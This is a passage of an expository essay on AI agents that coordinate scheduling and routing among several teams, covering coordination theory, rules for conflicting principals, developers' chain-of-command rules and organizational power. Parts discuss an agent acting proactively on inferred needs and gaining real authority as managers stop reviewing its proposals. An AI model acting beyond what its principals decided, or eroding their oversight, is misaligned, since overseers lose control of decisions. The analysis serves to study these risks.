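# AI Agents as Coordinators Inside Human Organizations

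## What coordination work is and what it means to give it to an AI agent

Coordination work keeps other people's work from conflicting. It includes finding an hour when five people are free, passing a complaint to the team that can fix it, and noticing that two departments have planned around different launch dates. Managers, assistants and project leads have long done most of it, often alongside another job. By 2026 some companies had begun giving parts of it to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model. The model reads and writes text, and connections to other software let the agent act, for instance by sending a message or changing a calendar.

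Suppose a company has one test lab, and an AI agent keeps its calendar. Three teams ask the agent for the same week in March. Sales wants to show a prototype to a customer, Security wants to try to break into that prototype before it ships, and Product wants to try out a design change. Each team has a decent reason, but only one can have the week.

### Dependencies and the three jobs

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) gives the usual definition of coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". The paper surveys computer science, economics, organization theory and other fields for ways one activity constrains another, and lists methods for handling each. Activities that do not depend on each other need no coordination. If the company in the example had three labs, it would have no conflict and little use for an agent.

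Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in their ten-year review *Coordination Theory*, stress that dependencies in this scheme lie between tasks, not between people or departments. An analyst can therefore ask what changes when a different actor takes over managing them. In one of their examples, waiters in a restaurant manage the dependency between cooking and eating. They take the order, so that the kitchen cooks what the customer wants, and they carry the food to the table. A terminal at the table could take the order instead, and eating would still depend on cooking. The agent with the lab calendar is in the waiter's position, since it runs no tests and needs no lab time itself.

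Some commentators object that coordination theory is not a theory because it contains no tested laws. Crowston and colleagues largely concede this and defend the theory as a set of concepts for recognizing known patterns in new cases. Those concepts are enough for sorting the work into jobs, but they don't predict how well an AI agent will do those jobs.

*Tools for inventing organizations* (Malone, Crowston and colleagues, 1999) reduces the list to three basic dependencies, called sharing, flow and fit. These correspond fairly well to scheduling, routing and reconciling, the jobs that companies now give to agents.

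Scheduling is mostly about sharing, where several activities need the same limited resource, as in the lab. A budget review that finance, legal and two regional managers must all attend is slightly different, because they also have to be free at the same time.

Routing deals with flow, where one activity produces something that another uses. Malone and colleagues break this down into getting the right thing to the right place at the right time. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) includes the example of a "Product Feedback Router", an agent that watches the workplace chat service Slack, support channels and public forums, and turns what customers write into prioritized tickets and a weekly summary. An agent that prioritizes tickets also influences which complaints a team reads first, which matters because the team's time is limited.

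Reconciling is the job of making separate pieces fit together. The textbook example is a car, whose engine, transmission and body come from different engineers. In an office, the pieces are usually plans. For example, marketing might have announced a May 1 launch and customer support might have hired temporary staff to start that day, while engineering's schedule runs to May 20. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out office and technical work, describes a similar chain in which a revised sales estimate may require an analyst to update a forecast, another team to confirm an assumption and a manager to authorize the release. Unlike the other two jobs, reconciling is often something nobody requests, because the conflict goes unnoticed until someone reads both documents.

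None of this settles who gets the lab. Malone and Crowston discuss almost the same situation, in which three workers in a job shop need one machine. The workers can go in order of arrival, use time slots fixed in advance, have a manager decide each clash, or bid for the machine. A standing order of priority would also work. Software can run any of these procedures, but they give the week to different teams. Order of arrival favors Sales if Sales wrote first, a priority list that puts safety checks above demonstrations favors Security, and bidding favors whoever has money left in the budget. So the agent needs an arbitration rule, which is a rule for choosing between instructions when it cannot follow all of them. If nobody in the company chooses that rule, the agent will improvise one.

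Coordination is also harder with people than with machines. Malone and Crowston observe that in a computer program, the programmer controls the incentives of every module. In an organization, goals nearly always conflict to some degree, and people may be unable or unwilling to report theirs accurately. For example, sales may call its demonstration urgent when the customer would be happy to come in April. An agent that accepts every claim of urgency will favor the team that makes the most of them.

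### What sets a coordinator agent apart

A coordinator agent is an AI agent that schedules, routes or reconciles work among several people or teams and can act in their shared tools. Three other kinds of system resemble it, but evidence about them applies only partly to coordinator agents.

The familiar chatbot that one person uses has a single principal, meaning one person or body on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between serving one principal and serving several. With one principal, every possible action $a$ has a single value $u(a)$, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. With $N$ principals, each action has $N$ values, $u_1(a), \dots, u_N(a)$, and an action that scores well for one principal may score badly for another. For example, booking the lab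 for Security scores well for Security but poorly for Sales. "The best action" is therefore undefined until someone specifies how to combine the values.

The technology is built around a single user. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard format for training conversations has one slot for "the user". When several people write to the same model, the software typically puts all their messages in that slot, labeled with their names. The model then has to work out from the text who is speaking and what standing that person has. The agent may also see more information than any one of the people it works for, so it has to judge what it can share with whom. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues interviewed employees of a large technology company whose teams shared an agent. One compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them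 what they should be doing".

A personal agent acts for one person only, even when it deals with colleagues and their agents. Xu and colleagues mention Claude Duet, an experimental October 2026 release that checks its user's connected applications, prepares briefings and continues delegated tasks while the user is away. Personal agents could also handle the lab. Each of the three teams would send its own agent to negotiate, and none of the agents would be responsible for the lab as a whole. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent that serves every user with a team of agents that each serve one user, when both arrangements draw on a scarce resource such as a clinic's calendar or a shared computing budget.

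The choice between centralized and decentralized coordination is older than language models. Malone and Crowston describe formal models in which either a central decision maker collects all the information and assigns the tasks, or each client announces a task and takes bids. The central arrangement needed less coordination effort but was more vulnerable when a processor failed, while the decentralized market withstood failures but needed many more messages. Those models treated the parts as processors with queues and left out most features of a real office, including the possibility that a central decision maker functions perfectly but favors somebody.

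The last neighboring role is an AI that directs only other AIs. *InconLens* (2026) describes the common design, in which a central "orchestrator" splits a user's request into intermediate goals, assigns the pieces to specialized worker agents, monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. On a diagram, the orchestrator looks like a coordinator agent, but its workers normally have no competing interests. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for instance, studies teams of agents that pursue a shared goal, with no adversarial roles. An orchestrator can cancel a worker's task without objection, while a coordinator agent has to deal with teams such as Sales, which may object because a customer already has a plane ticket.

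Products that fit the definition of a coordinator agent are on sale. One of them, Claude Tag, places a single agent in a Slack channel to work with everyone there, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026).

### How such an agent works

Xu and colleagues divide a working agent into a model and a "harness". The model interprets the situation and proposes actions. The harness is ordinary software that collects the text the model will read, carries out the actions it proposes, stores its memory and handles errors. Both operate on a workspace of files, messages, calendars and other people, which keeps changing whether or not the agent is running. At each step, the harness gathers context, the model proposes an action, the harness performs it, and the result becomes part of the context for the next step.

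The work begins with reading. Sales posts its request in the lab's channel, and the agent picks it up because someone tagged it or because it monitors the channel. What it can read depends on access control, the rules on who may see or change which information. Microsoft's *How Channel Agent works* describes one such agent, which works in a Microsoft Teams channel. By default, it draws on the channel's messages and on transcripts of meetings it joins, but not on group chats. If Security and Product had settled the matter in a group chat, an agent designed this way would miss the decision. Too much access is also a problem. Microsoft warns that the agent may gather and share context across information barriers, which companies set up to keep certain groups from exchanging information.

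The agent then needs memory, because earlier agreements affect who gets the lab. Sales, for example, may have given up its week in January in return for first pick in March. Designs differ in how such facts enter memory. Microsoft's agent adds a meeting summary to its knowledge only after a person approves it, while OpenAI describes agents that remember what they have learned and improve as teams correct them in conversation. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent's memory should distinguish between preferences, commitments and authorizations. A lab agent might store a preference ("Product likes to start on a Monday"), a commitment ("Product promised the week to Security") and an authorization ("the lab manager allows swaps"). If it treats them all as the same kind of fact, it will eventually break a promise to satisfy a preference.

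The agent can change things only by calling tools. For example, it makes a booking by sending a structured request to the calendar software. In the company that Qadri and colleagues studied, the agent had its own account, and teams gave it access to documents as they would for a colleague. OpenAI lets companies require a person's approval before an agent sends an email or adds a calendar event. Xu and colleagues note that an action may go through before the agent has stored the confirmation. If the agent restarts at that moment and tries again, the lab has two bookings, so the agent has to check the calendar before retrying.

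Next, the agent posts the result where the teams can see it. For a routine booking, this is a courtesy. In the March dispute, Sales would also learn from the post that it had lost, and the agent might do better to escalate the conflict to a human with the authority to settle it instead of posting a final result.

Finally, the agent acts on a schedule. Much delegated work ends with delivery, but Xu and colleagues distinguish responsibilities that stay open across events, and managing a calendar is one of them. On the Friday before the booked week, the agent might check whether Security's build is ready and, if not, offer the lab to Product. It is then a proactive agent, one that acts on what it observes without being asked. The step from requested to proactive work can be larger than it looks. In one pair of examples from Qadri and colleagues, the agent they studied would, on request, send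 a user the background documents ten minutes before a meeting. Proactively, it would infer from a chat that the team needed a meeting and schedule one, although nobody had decided to meet.

### What agents can do in late 2026, and what remains to ask

Working over long periods is no longer the obvious obstacle for AI agents. Xu and colleagues report that agents such as Codex and Claude Code, with suitable orchestration, support work that runs over several days and many sessions. Paliskara and colleagues chose office-like tasks in which current leading models could handle each request on its own, so that any failure would come from coordination rather than an inability to do the tasks.

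The best-known measure of agents' progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are for people with little prior context, such as new hires. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Coordination depends heavily on context that a new hire lacks, such as who promised what to whom and whose deadlines are real, so a long horizon in programming is weak evidence that an agent can handle the lab.

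Whether it is a good idea to give the agent the lab's coordination work depends on four questions, and an agent could do well on one and badly on another. The first is whether the agent can do the work. This is the easiest to test, because we can check whether a meeting time suits everyone who must attend. The second is whose instructions the agent follows when they conflict. An agent could schedule every meeting correctly and still always side with the most senior person, or with the most insistent.

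The agent occupies a hub, the position through which most information or requests between teams pass, and whoever configures the agent shares in the influence that comes with it. Malone and Crowston cite a study of computerization decisions in 42 American local governments, which found that computers tended to reinforce the existing distribution of power because the people who already had power influenced how the computers were used. The study predates agents that could act for themselves by decades, so it is only weak evidence that such agents would have the same effect.

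Reducing the effort that coordination takes does not guarantee that the people around the agent will work better, because easier coordination can lead to more of it, much as cheap trains led people to travel more. Malone and Crowston describe an organization that used a computer conferencing system to help remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later, it had created almost as many new positions at the same grade for staff specialists, many of whom were helping to develop new computer systems. They read this as managerial effort moving from simple communication to more complex analysis, a change that may well have been worth having but that would not have shown up in a count of the managers who left.

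## Whose instructions should win: rules for an agent with several principals

The agent that keeps the lab's calendar needs a rule for resolving conflicting instructions before it can book the week in March. Economists and lawyers worked on versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and much of what they found still applies. They found no rule that suits every case, and most rules that sound fair give someone a reason to exaggerate.

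### The problem as a formula

Yang and colleagues write the agent's task as a maximization under constraints. Each action $a$, such as booking the week for Security, gets a score $W(a)$:

$$W(a) = w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

As before, each action $a$ has a separate value, or utility, for each of the $N$ users, written here as $U_i(a)$ for user $i$. That utility also depends on the user's private context $C_i$ (for example, Sales knows when its customer can travel) and level of authority $p_i$. The weight $w_i \ge 0$ sets how much user $i$'s utility counts in the sum.

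The agent must pick the highest-scoring action from $\mathcal{F}$, the set of actions it may take given the shared context $C^{\text{share}}$ (the calendar and anything else users have let the agent see) and an explicit policy $\Pi$. The policy contains two kinds of constraint. Under precedence, the agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone more senior. Under access control, it may reveal what is in $C_i$ only to people the policy authorizes.

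Authority can therefore enter as a weight on a user's utility or as a constraint on what the agent may choose. A user with a large weight can still lose if the other users' utilities add up to more, but a constraint applies however much the other users lose. If a precedence rule ranks Sales first, the agent books the week for Sales even when the security test would have caught a flaw that costs the company a year's revenue.

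The weights are "externally specified", meaning that someone other than the agent sets them. Yang and colleagues set them for their benchmark. In the test of conflicting instructions, they used lexicographic weights, under which the most senior person's wishes decide and the next person's matter only if the first is indifferent. For meetings, they weighted everyone equally and required a time that every necessary person could make. They left weights that vary by task for future work. In a company, whoever writes the agent's instructions sets the weights, perhaps an IT administrator who never thought of it as a decision about power. Yang and colleagues warn that if nobody sets them, the model may favor assertive wording or roles that come up often.

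Choosing a ranking is harder than applying one that somebody else has written. When applying a given ranking, the best models in that benchmark score about 97 out of 100 at picking the right requests.

### Five rules for one week in the lab

Suppose the agent has found two workable plans. Plan A gives Sales the March week, Product the week after, and Security a slot in April. Plan B gives Security the March week, Product the week after, and Sales the slot in April. Product slightly prefers B, because it would rather change the design once it knows where the holes are. On a common scale, the plans have these values:

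| | Sales | Security | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| Plan B | 2 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| Plan B, as Sales might misreport it | −1 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Precedence is the simplest rule, and the agent needs only an organization chart to apply it. If the head of Sales outranks the other two, the agent picks A, and the company gives up 2 units of value in exchange for a quick, predictable decision. But the chart often doesn't settle the conflict, since the heads of three departments may well sit at the same level. Even when it does, rank is a poor guide to who knows most about the matter. Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy in their benchmark "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that encoding seniority alone may reinforce existing imbalances of power.

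With equal weights, a weighted sum picks B by 16 to 14. If Sales has a weight of more than 1.25 and the others stay at 1, A wins, so an administrator who thinks of customers as "a bit more important" has decided the matter without examining it. The scale each team uses matters as much as its weight. Nobody in an office can measure utility directly, and if Sales habitually uses numbers twice as large as everyone else's, A wins by 24 to 18. In practice the agent would have to guess the numbers from messages, which favors teams that write vividly.

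Scoped authority, which covers only some matters, gives B if the company has put Security in charge of testing before a release. Yang and colleagues recommend something close to this for real deployments. They want authority to come from explicit policy on ownership, delegation and consent, and they want users to have a way to contest the agent's decision. The boundaries are hard to draw. Security may have the right to hold back an unsafe product without any right to the lab, in which case it can stop the shipment in May but can't claim the week in March. Sales will describe the week as a customer matter. Someone has to write down who owns lab time, and companies tend to discover that nobody has done so when two teams want the lab at once.

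Unanimity requires a plan that everyone accepts, so the result depends on what happens without an agreement. If the lab would stand empty, which is worth 0 to each team, plan B benefits all three teams but plan A does not benefit Security. Honest teams should then settle on B. But every team has a veto, so Sales can hold out for something better than B and the agent cannot overrule it. If Sales already has the booking, it has no reason to agree to any change. Unanimity suits decisions where a bad choice would be much worse than no decision, such as whether to share one team's confidential data with another.

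Finally, the agent can escalate by sending the two plans, with the reasons for each, to someone such as the head of operations. This is often right, but it takes a busy person's time. In the example, B beats A by 2 units, so if the time the head of operations spends deciding is worth more than that, the company would have done better to let the agent pick either plan. An agent that escalates every clash over a meeting room hands the coordination work back to the people who delegated it. Escalation also requires someone with authority over all three teams, and in a large company that person may be several levels up.

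The formula allows these rules to be combined. A company could use scoped authority for conflicts that its written policy covers, use a weighted sum for small conflicts that the policy doesn't cover, and escalate when two scopes overlap or the stakes are high. This works better than any single rule in the list because each rule fails in a situation that another handles.

### Why teams exaggerate, and what can be done about it

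Sales can manipulate the weighted sum by reporting that plan B is worth −1 to it, perhaps by telling the agent that the customer will walk away if the demonstration slips to April. Plan A then wins by 14 to 13. Sales gains 8 units, and the three teams together lose 2. Only the gap between the values Sales reports for the two plans affects the outcome, so Sales only has to exaggerate its preference for A from 8 units to a little over 10.

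A better formula would not remove the problem entirely. Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a procedure can produce at least three outcomes, and people may rank those outcomes in any order, then either one person always gets their way or someone will sometimes gain by misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which people submit numbers instead of rankings. The theorem applies only to procedures that involve no chance and no payments. Even then, opportunities to gain may be rare, and a team may not know enough about the others to tell which lie would help.

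The theorem does not apply when plans A and B are the only options. Security and Product prefer B, so B wins a simple vote by two to one, and no team can do better by voting against its own preference. A third plan can make such a vote worthwhile. Suppose plan C splits the March week between Sales and Product, Product likes C best, and Sales and Security each rank it second. If each team votes for its favorite, the three plans tie, and a company rule that breaks ties in favor of safety selects B, which gives the week to Security. Sales likes B least, so it would have done better to vote for C, which would then have won with two votes.

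Precedence is the exception the theorem allows. If the head of Sales always wins, neither the head of Sales nor anyone else can gain by lying about their own preferences. People can still gain from false claims such as "the head of Sales has already approved this", so the agent has to check those claims.

Economists have found several ways around the theorem, each of which drops one of its assumptions. One of them, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each team for the loss that its report causes the others. If Sales lies and gets plan A, Security and Product receive 4 units between them instead of 14, so Sales owes 10 units for a change worth only 8 to it and would do better by being honest. But even when every team is honest, Security owes 7 units, because without its report plan A would have won and the other two teams would have had 14 units instead of 7. Security is therefore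 charged for testing a prototype that the whole company needs to be safe. The mechanism also assumes that teams care about their budgets as much as about the lab, and that they don't collude.

Some decisions can be made so that no one gains by lying about their preferences, even without payments. Suppose three teams must agree on a launch date, and each has one ideal date and likes other dates less the further they are from it. If the ideal dates are May 1, May 20 and June 5, the agent can choose the middle one, May 20. The team that wants May 1 gains nothing by asking for April 1, because the middle date is still May 20. This works for dates, budgets and other quantities on a line, but not for the lab, where the question is who goes first.

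When decisions recur, a company can limit how often people may make strong claims, such as that a request is urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that the losses from misreporting shrink toward zero when people face many similar decisions and may make each kind of claim only as often as it is expected to be true. Sales might be allowed three urgent requests a quarter, which it would then save for customers who can't wait. The proof assumes that whoever sets the limit knows how often requests are really urgent, and that the circumstances of one decision don't predict those of the next. A limit of three would work poorly in a quarter with four real emergencies.

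An agent can also check what people tell it. The theorem assumes that people's preferences are private, but the customer's email about travel dates may be in a folder the agent can read. Checking is easier for software than for a manager and is probably the most useful remedy here, although it requires Sales to share its email with the agent.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who each try to influence one agent by offering payments tied to results, without agreeing among themselves or seeing exactly what the agent does. The principals induce an action at the lowest possible total cost, but it is generally not the action they would have chosen together. The exception is when cooperating principals could get the ideal action for the same cost as if they could watch the agent work.

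The economic model applies only loosely to an AI agent, which receives no bonus, but teams can influence the agent in other ways. If it learns from corrections, the team that corrects it most often influences it most, so each team has a reason to keep correcting it. In the model, the remedy is for the principals to agree first and offer one joint contract. For the lab, this would mean one policy for the agent, which the three teams agree on or their common superior sets.

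Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues brought the problem closer to AI in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). In an assistance game, a machine tries to serve a person while learning what that person wants from what they do. With several people, each has a reason to mislead the machine in their own favor. The paper examines a case in which people first choose among options for themselves, and the machine then acts to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs. Misleading the machine has a downside in this setting, because people have to live with the bad choices they make to do it.

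A second paper by the same group that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, proved that honest behavior is the best strategy when people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work. Suppose each team in the lab has a few hours of its own each month, and the agent learns the teams' priorities from how they spend those hours. To fake an urgent need for demonstrations, Sales would have to waste hours that it wants for something else. It has no reason to do this if it would lose more than the 8 units it stands to gain. The incentive to be honest weakens as people delegate more of the work to the agent.

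### What the developers have written

The companies that build the models have published their own rules for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" with five levels. In descending order of authority, they are root rules, which come only from the document itself; system rules, which OpenAI supplies; developer instructions; user instructions; and guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. If a company builds its lab agent on OpenAI's programming interface, the company's setup instructions count as developer instructions, and requests from Sales, Security and Product count as user instructions.

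The levels rank the company above its employees but put all end users together. Within a level, a later message that contradicts an earlier one replaces it. This is clearly right when one person changes her mind, but if three teams share an agent, a literal reading gives the lab to whoever wrote last. A team that understood this would send its request as late as possible. Similarly, anyone in a channel can redirect a task in Anthropic's Claude Tag.

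Another provision may matter even more for a coordinator agent. Under the 2025 text, quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. If Security types "book us the March week" directly to the agent, the sentence is an instruction, but if the agent finds it while searching the lab's channel with a tool, it is only information. Whether a colleague counts as a principal can thus depend on how the surrounding software delivers the message, which the colleague is unlikely to know.

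OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has an updated chain of command, which explains which instructions apply and how the model should resolve conflicts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged that the hierarchy "remains fundamentally unchanged".

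Two of the changes he describes matter for shared agents. The new text warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, and against it treating its prediction of a user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. An agent would do something very similar if it guessed each team's utilities, added them up and booked the lab without asking. The revision also moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. When an agent has only one user, that person often bears the side effects, but in the lab, Sales could waive the principle and Security would lose its week as a result.

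Anthropic's approach relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals that build on its models) and users. Each typically gets more trust than the next, but this is "not a strict hierarchy". A person's type depends on their role in the conversation, whatever their position elsewhere, so a chief executive who types into the lab's channel is a user, like the intern.

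In a genuine conflict between operator and user, Claude should lean toward the operator unless the operator's instructions would turn it against the user's basic interests. Askell and colleagues let an operator restrict how Claude helps users, for example, but not make it deceive users in ways that damage their interests. They also want Claude to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. If the company has told the agent to put Security first, the agent should at least tell Sales that it won't make the booking, so that Sales can take the matter to a human.

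This order, too, separates the company from its staff more clearly than it separates one employee from another. But the January 2026 text lets operators distinguish between employees themselves. They can widen or narrow what users may change, tell Claude to trust users' claims about their occupations, and grant a user as much trust as the operator has. A company could, for example, give the lab manager final say over the calendar. Under both developers' rules, the company's own setup instructions are therefore the natural place for the weights and the policy in Yang and colleagues' formula. If a company leaves them out, the outcome depends on the model's judgment or on the order in which messages arrive.

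### What the law asks of a human agent

Lawyers have long dealt with human agents who have two principals. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, starts from a duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the relationship. The agent therefore may not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party. For example, a broker hired by a seller cannot secretly negotiate for the buyer as well.

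An agent may act for both sides of a transaction if both agree, and then owes each of them good faith, fair dealing and disclosure. The agent must tell each side that it also acts for the other, and must pass on the facts that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect that side's judgment, unless that side already knows them or does not want to know them. Consent must cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so a vague blanket waiver is not enough.

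In the lab, these duties would require the agent to tell Sales that it also acts for Security, and to tell both if it has learned something that would change their minds. That standard seems reasonable, but there are serious objections to taking it from the law.

The plainest problem with applying agency law to AI agents is that software cannot owe a duty. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an agent in the legal sense must be a person. The duties would have to fall on the company that deploys the agent or the developer that built it. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for identifying problems of loyalty and hidden information, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. A human broker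 who betrays a client can lose the commission, but an AI agent earns no commission that could be taken away.

A second objection is that, in law, the assistant has only one principal. Sales and Security are parts of one company, and a human assistant who keeps the lab's calendar works for that company, whichever department head gives the orders. The assistant therefore has no dual loyalty and must do what the company wants, which depends on the company's policy on lab time. On this view, the law favors scoped authority, because department heads can instruct the assistant only within the authority the company has given them.

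The law of dual loyalty applies more naturally when the interests belong to different parties. For example, a supplier and its customer might share a channel and an agent that schedules deliveries for both. An employee might also ask the company's agent to help her prepare a complaint about a manager who uses the same agent. She may think of the agent as hers, although the company deployed it and she never consented to the conflict.

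The legal duty to share material facts with both sides can conflict with access controls, which may forbid the agent to reveal them. If Security has found a flaw so serious that the customer's visit would be pointless, Sales would want to know before it pays for the flights, but Security may have good reasons to keep the flaw secret for another week. A human agent in that position should get consent to disclose or stop acting for one of the two. An AI agent can similarly decline to settle the conflict itself and escalate it to someone the policy allows to know about the flaw.

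## How influence gathers at the center: arguments from the theory of organizations

When the agent escalates the March dispute to the head of operations, she decides who gets the lab, but she relies on a message the agent wrote. The agent picked the plans to compare, chose which facts to include and put one plan at the top. A human assistant would do the same, and researchers who study organizations noticed long ago that assistants can have more influence than their job titles suggest. They attribute this influence to an assistant's position between other people, knowledge that superiors lack, and control over the order in which choices come up. Nearly all of this theory is about people, so some of its reasoning may not hold for software.

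### Position: the hub on every path

Suppose the company has ten teams. If every team deals directly with every other, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 working relationships to maintain. If every team deals only with a hub, there are ten. This saving is the main reason to have a hub. But every message between any of the 45 pairs of teams now passes through the hub, and none passes through a third team.

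Network researchers measure this with betweenness centrality, which dates from work by Freeman in 1977. For each pair of teams $s$ and $t$, let $\sigma_{st}$ be the number of shortest paths between them and $\sigma_{st}(h)$ the number of those that pass through the hub $h$. The hub's score is the average of the ratio over all 45 pairs:

$$C(h) = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(h)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

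The score is 1 if the teams communicate only through the hub. If 15 of the pairs also keep talking directly, the score falls to two-thirds or less. A company can therefore weaken the hub's position fairly easily, for instance by having the heads of Sales and Security meet every week.

*Network Brokerage* (Kwon et al., 2020) traces research on brokers partly to this measure. Brokers are people who connect groups that otherwise have little contact. The best-known evidence comes from *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004), which mapped the discussions of supply-chain managers at a large American electronics company. The 89 people at the core of the network had 514 connections among them. Of these, 321 joined managers in the same business unit, 178 involved headquarters, and only 15, or 3 percent, ran directly between business units. Headquarters was the hub, and the business units would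 have had trouble reaching one another without it. When Burt removed the headquarters managers from the map, the average path between the remaining people grew from 3.2 steps to 5.2.

Managers whose contacts spanned several groups earned more, got better evaluations and won more promotions than peers of similar rank, age and location. Burt argues that they did better because they heard about problems and ideas earlier and could carry them between groups. He warns against treating the network itself as the cause ("Networks do not act, they are a context for action") and points out that this kind of brokerage is also an advantage in fraud and organized crime.

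An AI hub has no salary or career, so the rewards Burt measured don't directly apply to it. The advantage of seeing across groups passes to whoever can question the agent or read what it has stored. If all ten teams can do this, the agent may close the gaps that human brokers benefit from. Burt's simplest kind of brokerage is telling each group about the other's interests and difficulties, which an agent could do for everyone at once. If only one executive can question the agent, that executive becomes the best-informed person in the company. We can't tell from Burt's data which outcome is more likely, because his brokers were all people who kept what they learned in their own heads.

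Being on every path is also not enough to give power. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argued in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* that a department's power comes from being central, able to cope with uncertainty and hard to replace at the same time. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency* reproduces their example of an engineering department, which has power because it quickly repairs breakdowns that would disrupt other departments' work. The company's mail server also lies on all 45 paths, but it has no such power, because it copes with no uncertainty that anyone cares about and the company could replace it over a weekend.

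In *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, Medcof (1997) divides a unit's centrality into how much it deals with other units and how quickly the whole firm would stop if the unit did. A new lab agent scores high on the first and low on the second, since the teams could go back to a shared spreadsheet the same afternoon. It is also easy to replace. A year later, the agent may hold the only record of who swapped weeks with whom, including the promise that Sales would get first pick in March. The company can still change the underlying model, but it will hesitate to if it can't export that record. On this theory, an agent's influence should grow with the number of arrangements recorded only in its memory.

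Even when tested on people, the theory has had mixed results. In 1989, Hickson reported in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that earlier tests in small breweries and packaging factories had produced clear results. His group had chosen these sites because each had the same simple set of departments. Saunders (1990) surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities for *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* and found partial support for a modified version.

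A later dispute is more relevant to software. One account treats power as exchange, in which a department is powerful because others need what it has more than it needs what they have. This account is a poor fit for an agent that wants nothing from anyone. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argued instead that a department's power comes from its place in the workflow of the whole organization. If they are right, the lab agent can have influence without wanting anything, because the teams' work depends on what it does next.

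### Information: who really decides

The head of operations has the right to overrule the agent, but she may rarely use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." Their model explains how one party can hold formal authority while another has real authority.

A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike at first. The superior studies them and learns what each is worth with probability $E$. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability $e$. If the superior knows the values, she picks the project she likes best and ignores any advice. If she doesn't know but the subordinate does, he recommends his own favorite and she approves it, because at least one of the other projects would be a disaster and she can't tell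 which. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

Now put the head of operations in the superior's place and the agent in the subordinate's. The probabilities below are illustrative:

| | $E$ | $e$ | She decides | The agent's proposal goes through | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the teams' messages; the agent is mediocre | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
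| She still reads them; the agent improves | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| She stops reading; the agent stays good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The agent's real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.81, although its formal authority is zero in every row. Better software accounts for only 0.16 of the increase, and the rest comes from the manager no longer reading the underlying material. A manager who reads only the agent's summary counts as not reading, because the summary is part of the recommendation.

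She has a good reason to stop and spend her time on other work. Let $B$ be the value of the best plan to the company, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of that value the company can expect when the agent's favorite plan goes through. In the model, the benefit of her being a little more certain is $(1-\alpha e)B$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the agent's improvement from $e = 0.5$ to $e = 0.9$ cuts this benefit from $0.55B$ to $0.19B$, about two-thirds.

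Whether the company loses from this change depends on $\alpha$. Its expected value is $0.6B + 0.2\alpha B$ in the first row and $0.1B + 0.81\alpha B$ in the last, so it gains if $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.82. The change also saves her time. The middle row is better than either, but it requires her to keep reading after most of her reason to do so has gone. She needs to know $\alpha$ to judge how much to read, but she can only learn it by reading.

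Aghion and Tirole list circumstances in which superiors lose real authority, including overload, urgent decisions and several superiors sharing one subordinate. All three are common with a coordinator agent. It makes many small decisions, often within minutes, and the heads of Sales, Security and Product may each hope that one of the others is checking them.

In their model, the loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects if his superior is unlikely to overrule him. This benefit carries over poorly to AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that an AI has no significant cost of effort once built, so a company doesn't need to motivate it with authority. They rebuild the model around the effort of the human who works beside the AI. Their AI finds the answer with probability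 $E$, and when it does, it picks the company's preferred project.

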